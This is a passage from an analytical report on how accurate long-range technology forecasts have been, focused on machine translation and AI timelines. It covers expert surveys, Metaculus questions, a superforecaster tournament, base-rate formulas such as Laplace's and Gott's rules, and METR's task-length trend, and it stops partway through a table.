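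How fast accuracy falls is less clear. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the clairvoyant check, wrote that the accuracy of experts on world politics declined "toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The experts scored 0.027 for forecasts one or two years ahead and 0.021 for longer ones, mostly three to five years, on a measure of how well they separated events that happened from events that did not. Open Philanthropy graded 743 predictions about its own grants and found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon, though its staff chose what to predict and may have avoided the hardest long-range questions.

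In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts over a full 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked 47 people for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The team graded the answers with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast of an event that never happens scores 0.81, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

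On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Giving every country the true average probability for each period would have scored about 0.07. No one could have known that average in advance, so the specialists did well to beat it. On borders, both groups again beat the average rate, but there was no real difference between the specialists, at 0.097, and the others, at 0.092. Errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast with the horizon as errors about nuclear weapons.

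These results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but the questions were unusually favourable to forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately picked slow-moving subjects, and the nuclear result rests on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists could also see which countries had weapons programmes in 1988, whereas a forecaster in 1997 had no comparable programme to watch for signs of the Transformer.

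Economists have had some success forecasting this far ahead. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tests statistical models on long annual records from many countries. For variables that tend to return to a usual level, a simple model gave forecast ranges that were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. Those ranges are based on many decades of data, which machine translation does not have.

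### Forecasts of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". This forecast is easy to grade because it has a deadline and says "any", so a single job that no machine could do in 1985 is enough to make it false. Machines still could not do thousands of jobs that year.

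Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also forecast in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years late. It won mainly by examining far more positions than earlier programs could, so Simon and Newell were right about the event and roughly right about the method, but they badly underestimated the computing it would take. Doing any work a man can do, by contrast, needed methods that nobody had in 1965 or in 1985.

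In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Many of the dates had not yet come, so they could not calculate a hit rate and looked instead for patterns that would make the predictions suspicious. More than a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to be interesting but late enough that the forecaster may have retired before anyone checks. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no evidence for it.

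A forecast that always puts human-level AI twenty years away could be honest, although a date that keeps receding, as in the Japanese forecasts about cancer, looks like a sign of bad forecasting. If human-level AI depends on a breakthrough that has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year, the median wait is twenty years, and it will still be twenty years after a decade without success. But on that assumption there is only a one-in-eight chance of going sixty years without the breakthrough, so a forecaster who keeps waiting should eventually lower the 3.4%.

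The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had identified experts using a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options, so experts who used a model were counted as amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The predictions they collected may still show that experts do no better than amateurs, but the published comparison does not, and people still quote it.

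Muehlhauser concluded in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have often exaggerated it. After 1973, few experts described human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. The second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task and that companies could sell. The joke that AI researchers have always promised success in twenty years is therefore unfair to most of them. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the collected forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

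### What kind of mistakes the forecasters made

Some forecasts failed because the predicted breakthrough never came. Human hibernation is the clearest example on Kahn and Wiener's list, and Simon's forecast for 1985 failed the same way. Others failed because people did not want an invention they could have had. Engineers tested nuclear explosions for digging, and automated department stores were technically possible long before 2000. Translation forecasts could also fail this way, since a court may refuse a computer interpreter that works well.

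Forecasts often get dates wrong. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event as often as they underestimated it. Forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to come true at some point, while quantitative methods predicted the timing best. Kott and Perconti's figures imply that at least six of the 15 military forecasts that were less than half true concerned subjects still under active research, so some of them may come true late.

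Missed breakthroughs hardly appear in these scores, because graders check only what somebody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study and others like it. A list of ten modest predictions could score 100% even if it left out the most important invention of the period. The Japanese panels' error about cloning came to light only because someone had asked about livestock. Hit rates therefore neither refute nor support the claim that the future depends on breakthroughs nobody has thought of. Even low rates are mostly due to inventions that people did think of but that failed to arrive.

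### What survives the objection that old forecasts are too vague

In a 2019 essay, Muehlhauser argues that most long-range forecasts are too vague to grade. Even some precise ones are impossible to check. A 1967 forecast said that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who tried to grade it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Muehlhauser also points out that hardly any of the forecasters had reason to think anyone would check their forecasts, so they had little incentive to be careful.

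The objection rules out using any of these hit rates as the probability that a new forecast will come true. For example, the 76% success rate of military forecasts does not show that a forecast about translation has a 76% chance of success.

Even allowing for vagueness, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. For them to be well calibrated at 90%, Albright's judges would have to have wrongly failed 45 of the 55 forecasts they rejected, which is hard to believe of a list that includes months of human hibernation. The finding that forecasts about computers and communication did better than those in other fields is also fairly secure, because three studies found something similar and each applied one set of grading rules to every field, although Kott and Perconti's judges varied from field to field. A vague forecast can still be plainly wrong if it fails on every reasonable reading, as Simon's did.

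Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by naming the judges in advance. Muehlhauser's example is a Metaculus question about whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Nobody could define "convincing" exactly, so two named people would decide, and three named physicists would vote if those two disagreed. Someone forecasting whether a computer will capture an author's voice could likewise name a panel of literary translators. A twenty-year forecast would also have to allow for judges who retire, die or refuse to answer.

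## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting tournaments

Since 2016, several groups have collected checkable forecasts about AI. The groups define each event in advance and ask for probabilities, which almost none of the older forecasters gave. These surveys and tournaments are too recent to show how a twenty-year forecast turns out, but they do show how far off forecasters are after a few years and how much the answers depend on how the question is asked.

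### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 (21%) replied. On average, they had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than a sample of those who did not reply, but this probably had little effect on the results, because neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates people gave. Forecasts differed much more by the region where people had studied. Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

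The survey took about twelve minutes. Each person answered a random selection of the questions, so only 24 to 52 people gave dates for each of the 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or translating a text. The researchers asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

They put the questions in two forms. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance that the event would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points, and a computer fitted a smooth curve through them. The researchers then averaged the curves:

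P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the event will have happened within t years, and n is the number of people. The published date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%. If three researchers give a task chances of 90%, 50% and 10% within eight years, the average is 50% and the published forecast is eight years, although only one of the three would have given that as their own 50% date.

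The gamma distribution used to model the forecasts always reaches 100% eventually, so the calculation cannot represent an answer of "never". RAND's panellists in 1964 could give that answer, and some did.

### The questions about translation

According to the survey's summary, researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. But the question asked only when a computer would translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator. It covered most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Slator pointed out in 2017 that the comparison was with an amateur, but a caption in the paper describes all the tasks in its chart as matching experts or professionals.

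Two other questions were about harder tasks. In one, the computer has to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from films with subtitles in that language, although it may have learned other languages in the usual way. In the other, it has to translate a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of experts, using a single document written in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone.

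| Task | 10%, 50% and 90% chance by | Pooled even chance | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2019, 2023, 2031 | 2024 | Probably met |
| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 2021, 2026, 2031 | 2026 | No clear test |
| Translate a new language from one bilingual text | 2026, 2036, 2066 | 2032–33 | Open |

The dates in the second column are medians from the people who gave years, and the pooled dates combine both forms of the question.

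In early 2023, a researcher at Rethink Priorities graded all 32 tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* and marked all three translation tasks as not yet met. For the comparison with amateurs, the grader relied partly on three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than a computer. One reader disagreed after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Another, who speaks English and Italian, said the computer was usually better than he was but struggled with idioms.

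The WMT contest has since provided better evidence. In 2025 the best systems beat a professional's draft when translating into Chinese and from Czech, and came close to a professional's draft in Egyptian Arabic. An untrained bilingual would presumably score lower than a professional, and Microsoft's 2018 system had already beaten non-professionals at translating Chinese news. Nobody has run the survey's exact test, and speech and legal texts remain weak points, but the forecast date of 2024 looks right to within a year or two.

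The researchers got the date about right without knowing which methods would dominate translation by then. In mid-2016 the Transformer did not exist, and no one was translating with large language models. The forecast was a success, but it covered only one task over eight years.

The other two tasks are harder to judge. Developers do not restrict their systems to subtitled films, so ordinary progress in speech translation is weak evidence about the subtitled-film task. In 2024 Google reported the closest test to the Rosetta Stone task, which used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Its Gemini 1.5 Pro model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. But that material was a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences, which is far more help than the single document the task allows, and the model was compared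 with one learner rather than a team of experts.

### The disagreement behind a median

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated much of the survey in late 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and the 352 people who had replied in 2016. They again used an untrained bilingual as the standard for translation, but asked when somebody would match that standard and make the result public, because a claim about what a laboratory could do is difficult to check.

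Nine of the people from 2016 estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of translation at this level. Their answers ranged from one year to 200. The median was ten years, or 2029, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6 to 15 years. The mean was 30.6 years, but about nine without the 200-year answer.

A new group of 19 researchers gave a median of five years, or 2024. At least one was 90% sure that computers had already reached the standard, while another thought it would take twenty years to reach an even chance. All were specialists in machine learning, and anyone could already try the technology on a phone, so part of their disagreement was about how well it worked at the time. "Most types of text" is vague, and someone who tries a news story in French will form a different view from someone who tries a joke in Czech.

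The groups are so small that the gap between the 2024 and 2029 medians may be due to chance. A reader who saw only one median would not know that an equally qualified group had given a date five years earlier or later.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

The two forms of question should give matching answers. Someone who thinks there is an even chance within five years should also say 50% when asked for the chance within five years. In the 2019 survey, the median wait for an even chance of human-level translation was five years, but the people who gave probabilities put the chance within five years at only 30%. The difference was smaller in 2016, when the people who gave years said seven and those who gave probabilities reached 50% at ten.

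The form of the question matters more for distant events. In 2016, people asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines would be better than people at every task gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Grace and colleagues found no clear evidence about which form produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

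Zhang and colleagues questioned some people twice, and the results show how misleading the average can be. The pooled date for machines being better than people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance. Among the 27 who gave years, the median wait fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date about four years earlier. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The first group's answers had become slightly more optimistic, while the second group's had become more pessimistic.

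Describing the event differently can change forecasts even more. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The pooled forecast was an even chance in 45 years. They asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the forecast was 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. One possible reason for the 77-year gap is that people who think about whole jobs remember parts, such as calming an angry customer, that do not come to mind when they think about "tasks".

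The pooling method also differed. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that describe each person's curve, and did the same with the 2016 answers, to reduce the effect of extreme answers.

| Task in the 2016 survey | Even chance, averaging the curves | Even chance, median method |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | 2021 |
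| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2033 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | 2059 |

The two methods use the same answers and agree closely about the near future, but they differ by eight to ten years about the last two tasks. Any "experts' forecast" for 2046 therefore depends on the method of calculation as well as the experts' opinions.

### From 2016 to 2023

Grace and others repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 survey, by far the largest, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

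| Survey | Researchers | Machines better at every task | Machines able to do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 289 | 2060 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 date is for an easier target than "every task". Zhang and colleagues asked the new group when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Oddly, the two dates are almost the same. Respondents seem to have given a date for something like human-level AI in general, without adjusting much for the definition.

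The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The date for the automation of all jobs moved 48 years earlier in the same survey. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Revising a forecast after important news is sensible, but a shift this large means that many respondents had not expected that year's developments. The 2023 survey also sampled a different population, covering six publication venues instead of two.

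Forecasts for individual tasks have moved even further. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast date for a computer-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034 by the median method. Zhang and colleagues think progress in Transformer language models may explain the change.

Researchers in these surveys are not always well informed about their own field. A reader of the Rethink Priorities analysis looked through the raw data from 2022 and complained that respondents still put several tasks about five years away, though ChatGPT did some of them within months and a computer had done at least one before the survey. The person who graded the forecasts agreed that many looked bad but noted that others had moved sensibly. For example, the median forecast for AI producing a top-forty song had fallen from ten years away to about five.

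### Why a question about professional translators closed in 2018

Surveys collect one answer from each person, while Metaculus lets people change a forecast until the question closes and awards points for accuracy. The site's 2017 question about professional translators resolved in October 2018, more than two years before the median forecast of January 2021. The forecast gave a 50% chance to the period from August 2019 to August 2023, so the result also came before that range.

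The question asked when a system would score 45 on BLEU for English into French. Despite its title, it did not require anyone to compare a computer with a professional translator. Its writer took 50 as the level of professional human translation and 40.56 as the best published result, and "split the difference". The resolution criteria required only a credible research paper that used comparable test texts.

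The most likely basis is *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, a paper from Facebook researchers that appeared in August 2018. Back-translation makes extra training material. To improve an English–French system, researchers take ordinary French text, have another system translate it into English, and train on the resulting pairs. The English side contains mistakes, but people wrote the French side, which the system has to learn to produce. Adding 31 million such sentences to 35.7 million pairs translated by people raised the score from 42.9 to 45.6.

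The system used a Transformer, and researchers had been using versions of back-translation for years. It relied on no new breakthrough, so the forecasters were wrong about what refining existing methods could do.

The result was also close. Programs that calculate BLEU first separate punctuation from words, and they do so in different ways. With a standard program applied to ordinary text, the same translations scored 43.8, which would not have been enough. The 45.6 score was the one comparable with earlier papers, so the resolution was fair by the rule. The translation company DeepL had reported 45.9, but not in a research paper.

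A BLEU score of 45 is weak evidence about professional quality. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) reports that a system of this type, which Facebook entered in the 2018 WMT contest, ranked sixth by BLEU and first with human judges. In 2019 another system trained on a great deal of back-translated text came eighth by BLEU and first with the judges. A metric that can rank the judges' favourite sixth cannot show whether a system has caught up with people. A forecaster who believed in 2017 that computers would still be behind professionals in late 2018 was right about translation but lost points on the question.

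In September 2023, Metaculus asked a narrower question over a much easier horizon, whether large language models would become the state of the art in machine translation that year. The 45 forecasters gave it a 98% probability, and it resolved as yes in December, although that year's WMT organisers were more reserved about GPT-4. The forecasters were almost certain three months ahead, but nobody could have named the method in 2016.

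An analysis published by Open Philanthropy scored Metaculus forecasts about AI in general. It covered questions whose answer is a date or quantity and used a logarithmic score, which is zero for someone who spreads the probability evenly over the permitted range and positive for someone who does better. About 70% of the predictions scored above zero when their questions closed. The average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all questions of this kind on the site, so forecasters knew something about AI but much less than they knew about other subjects. These scores are for the last forecasts before closing, when the answer is often almost known.

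Forecast dates for general AI have been much less steady. On Metaculus, forecasters predict when a single system will be able to pass a long conversation test, answer questions on many subjects, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a model car. In 2020 the median forecast was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, and between 2025 and 2026 it moved later. Nobody can score these medians yet, but those from 2020 and 2024 cannot both have been good estimates.

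### A tournament with superforecasters

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Philip Tetlock helped to found the institute. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts, mostly on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. From June to October they made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Most of the questions were about disasters as far ahead as 2100, but the organisers added shorter-term ones so that they could later check participants' accuracy.

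The institute published scores for the shorter-term questions in 2025. One asked forecasters when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported scores at gold-medal level. On four questions about AI tests, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

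Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups across all subjects. Participants overestimated some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. People who did better on the short-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about the distant risks, so testing forecasters over three years gives little help in finding the best twenty-year forecasters.

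In 2025 the institute also began surveying a standing panel of AI experts at regular intervals, and continued in 2026. A fixed panel makes changes of opinion easier to interpret, because when respondents differ each time, as in most of the surveys since 2016, some of the change may come from who replied. Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 of the original 352 respondents across their two surveys.

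### Which way the errors ran

The forecasts with the clearest results are these:

| Event | Forecast made | Even chance by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French BLEU score of 45 | 2017–18 | January 2021 | October 2018 |
| Translation as good as an untrained bilingual's | 2016 | 2024 | Probably by 2025 |
| Beat top poker players | 2016 | About 2020 | July 2019 |
| Beat people at all Atari games | 2019 | 2024 | March 2020, but disputed |
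| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2016 | 2022 | Not by early 2023 |

The dispute about Atari is over the wording. Zhang and colleagues counted the task as done when DeepMind published its Agent57 program in March 2020. Their respondents had predicted 2024 only five or six months earlier. Three years later, the grader at Rethink Priorities still marked the task as not done. Angry Birds may be a different sort of failure, since hardly any large laboratory has tried it.

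Most of the events in the table that have happened came earlier than forecast. This partly reflects which forecasts can be scored so far. If forecasters predicted an event for 2035, anyone scoring them in 2025 can find an error only if the event has already happened. If the event comes late, the error will not show until after 2035. A list of long-range forecasts already proved wrong will therefore always make forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

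A fairer method is to count how many events a whole set of forecasts implied should have happened by now. The Rethink Priorities grader did this for the 32 tasks from 2016. The experts' probabilities implied that about nine would be feasible by early 2023, and the grader counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for giving every task a 50% probability. It would have been 0.26 if they had predicted waits one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had predicted waits correspondingly shorter. On this evidence, the experts had no overall bias toward early or late dates, because they expected progress too late in text and programming and too early in games and robotics, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

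These scores depend on the grader's judgement. The grader marked writing a high-school essay as beyond AI in February 2023, and readers objected. Counting that task as done would have raised the experts' score to 0.24, hardly better than the score for answering 50% to everything. Zhang and colleagues, who used stricter verdicts and an earlier deadline, found that the 2016 answers implied about four completed tasks by January 2022, but they counted two. The difference could have been due to chance, but it suggested that the forecasts were too early.

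Since 2022, forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more consistently. The tournament's participants did so on average for all four AI tests, and the 2023 survey moved most dates earlier. But moving every date earlier in response would include the dates for robots, where the 2016 survey was too optimistic.

Errors in short-range forecasts are large relative to how far ahead the forecasts looked. In the tournament, the experts expected the gold medal to take about eight years and the superforecasters about thirteen, but it took three. Most of the missed dates in the table were off by one to five years, on forecasts that looked two to eight years ahead. Experts give much wider ranges for distant events. The 2019 survey's pooled forecast gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2041, 50% by 2060 and 80% by 2088. In the 2016 survey, the median dates for AI translating a newly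 discovered language were 2026 for a 10% chance and 2066 for a 90% chance.

Ranges that wide may still be too narrow, because they reflect how unsure the respondents felt and nobody has yet checked them over twenty years. The Metaculus translation question resolved outside the middle half of its forecast after little more than a year. Some of the events that did happen took less than half the time people expected. If a median of 2046 for the short-story test were wrong by the same proportion, computers would pass it before 2036. The laundry forecast shows that the wait can also be longer than expected, but nobody yet knows how much longer.

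## Calculating a forecast from trends and base rates

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from the historical record, without asking experts. She can start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases, or extend a measured trend. The calculations are short, and most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count.

### Breakthroughs as random arrivals

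Seismologists do not know when the next large earthquake will hit a region, but they can count past earthquakes and work out the chance of at least one in the next thirty years. The same formula works for breakthroughs if they arrive at random and at a steady average rate:

P(at least one in t years) = 1 − e^(−rt)

Here r is the average number of breakthroughs a year, e is about 2.718, and e^(−rt) is the chance that t years pass without a breakthrough. The main method of machine translation changed three times in the 77 years from Weaver's memorandum to 2026, so r is 3/77, or 0.039 a year. Over twenty years, rt is 0.78, which gives a 46% chance of no breakthrough and a 54% chance of at least one.

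Other ways of counting give other answers:

| What the forecaster counts | Breakthroughs a year | At least one by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Three changes of method since 1949 | 0.039 | 54% |
| Two since 1990 | 0.056 | 67% |
| Five since 1949, with attention and the Transformer | 0.065 | 73% |
| One since 2014 | 0.083 | 81% |

One reason to prefer the recent periods is that far more people, money and computing power go into the field now than in 1960. But the 81% depends on a single event, and a forecaster in 1985, after 36 years without a change of method, could not have calculated a rate.

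Even the longest period leaves the rate very uncertain. Three breakthroughs in 77 years give a 90% confidence interval of about 0.011 to 0.10 breakthroughs a year. The chance of at least one breakthrough in the next twenty years is 19% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher.

The formula also assumes that breakthroughs arrive independently of one another, but in translation they have not. There were none for about forty years, and then attention led to the Transformer, and the Transformer to large language models, within a decade. If breakthroughs cluster, long gaps and sudden bursts are both more likely than the formula implies.

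A breakthrough in 2045 would probably come too late to affect translation in 2046, because new methods have recently taken one to three years to get from a strong result to general use. Counting only breakthroughs that arrive by 2043 lowers the 54% to 48%.

The biggest limitation is that 54% is only the chance that some new method will arrive, and we can't work out from it what that method will do. The Transformer's main advantage at first was faster training. A future method might make translation ten times cheaper, and so count as a breakthrough, without translating short stories any better.

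### Laplace's rule and the time already elapsed

The arrival formula needs at least one past event. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule in the eighteenth century that also works for something that has never happened. It starts from two assumptions: that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

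m / (n + m + 1)

The rule comes from multiplying the chances of repeated failure. After n failures, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that happens, the chance of yet another is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Most terms cancel in the product, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) as the chance of m more failures. Subtracting that from 1 gives the rule.

In early 2016, when Alec Ross forecast a translating earpiece within ten years, 67 years had passed since Weaver's memorandum. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 10/(67 + 10 + 1), or about 13%. Google released earphones with a translation feature the next year. Events with a 13% chance happen often enough that this does not refute the rule, but anyone following the research could have made a better forecast, because the rule uses only the number of years that have passed.

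The forecaster also chooses the starting year. Nobody could have built such an earpiece in 1949, so a forecaster might start counting in 2011, when Google released an experimental speech translator for phones. Then n is 5 and the chance rises to 10/16, or 63%.

Laplace's starting assumption is also a problem for hard goals. With n at 0 and m at 1, the rule gives an even chance of success in the first year. Few people would accept that for general AI, a program that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person.

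Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapted the rule for general AI. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, his model treats the development of general AI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses the chance for the first trial using other evidence, such as how long other ambitious research goals took. If the first year's chance is 1 in k, the formula becomes

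m / (n + m + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a research field, 64 years had passed by 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance for the sixteen years to 2036. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 9%, and 1 in 300 gives 4%. Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%. He also tried counting trials in researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years. Both have grown quickly, so a few recent years can contain more trials than several early decades.

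Some readers object that research has no clear first trial, and that each attempt differs from the last. Failing to build general AI on a computer from 1960 is very weak evidence about the chances in 2030. The calculation also leaves out everything people know about what AI can already do. Davidson later changed his mind a great deal when he took such evidence into account. In November 2026, after a report on how far AI had sped up research inside one company, he wrote in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized".

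The astrophysicist Richard Gott used elapsed time in a similar way. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that his visit came at a random moment in its existence. There was then an even chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. If so, it would stand for another third to three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit.

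In Gott's argument, the chance that something n years old will end within m more years is m/(n + m), almost the same as Laplace's rule. Large language models have competed with the best translation systems for about three years. By Gott's argument, another method has an even chance of replacing them between 2027 and 2035, and an 87% chance of doing so by 2046. The arrival formula gave 54% for nearly the same question from the same history.

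The weak point of Gott's formula is its assumption that we ask how long a method will last at a random moment in its life. People are especially likely to ask when the method has just arrived, and the formula then underestimates how long it will last. For general AI, the formula may instead overestimate the wait. A reader of Open Philanthropy's post about Davidson's report argued that interest in the question grows as the event gets closer. If the number of people asking keeps doubling, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling before the event.

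### Trends that continue through changes of method

A forecaster who extends a trend starts from what computers can do now. Supporters of this approach argue that a trend can already include breakthroughs. Each method improves quickly, then slowly, and researchers replace it when the gains run out, so overall performance may rise smoothly even though nobody could have predicted the next method.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated how much calculation the human brain does and extrapolated the fall in computing costs to find when a machine could match it. He expected a personal computer to do so by 2030. Kurzweil found that the amount of calculation a thousand dollars could buy had kept growing since 1900, as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Graders have scored his forecasts at anywhere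 from 7% to 78%.

These curves are good evidence about computing, but it is hard to infer ability from computing, as it was for neural translation in 1997. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made this easier in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and found that errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text and computing. A developer can therefore train a few small models and calculate how well a much larger one will predict text before building it. But the calculation applies to one kind of network, and a lower error in predicting text can't be converted into a score for translating Icelandic.

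*This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, by the translation company Translated, plots a curve for translation itself. The company gains when customers believe that its systems are improving fast. It timed professional translators as they corrected more than 2 billion computer suggestions, and divided the time by the number of words. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023 (The Next Web, 2023). The target is 1 second a word, the time a top professional takes to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. The company projects that computers will reach it in about 2028.

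The line was nearly straight, although translators moved from statistical to neural systems and then to the Transformer. Translated had expected a sudden drop with each new type of system, and suggests that the improvement was gradual because translators switched whenever they liked. This is the best evidence from translation that a trend can continue through a breakthrough, though it covers only about eight years and two changes of system.

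The company's choices about the data affect how far the line can be trusted:

- It used only six target languages with plenty of text: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The result may not hold for others.
- It removed every sentence that the translator left unchanged. Better systems produce more such sentences, so the curve leaves out a growing share of the best output and probably understates progress.
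- It measured time, which also depends on the editing software and on how carefully translators check. Translated considers these effects negligible, partly because the number of errors left in the finished work hardly changed.

The forecast depends on the shape of the curve as well as the data. A straight line from 3.5 seconds to 2 seconds reaches 1 second in 2028, but it also reaches zero in 2033, which is impossible. If editing time instead falls by the same percentage each year, it reaches 1 second in about 2032. The two curves fit the same two points but differ by four years on a forecast only five years ahead. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, a page about its newer system Lara, still describes the decline as linear and parity as something the company is moving toward.

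### Task length and its doubling time

The most widely discussed trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure, which this report calls task length. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then tests an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The system's task length is the human working time at which that chance is 50%. A task length of two hours does not mean that the system works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time.

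In 2025 METR estimated that task length had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 89 days. The growth over a period is

2^(days in the period / doubling time)

Over five years (1,826 days), a doubling time of 207 days gives 8.8 doublings, or about 450-fold growth. A doubling time of 89 days gives 20.5 doublings, or about 1.5-million-fold growth. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring lengths above 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the slower rate would lead to tasks that take a person about three and a half years of full-time work, and the faster rate to tasks that take about 12,000 years.

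Much of the gap comes from the choice of starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in five years, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
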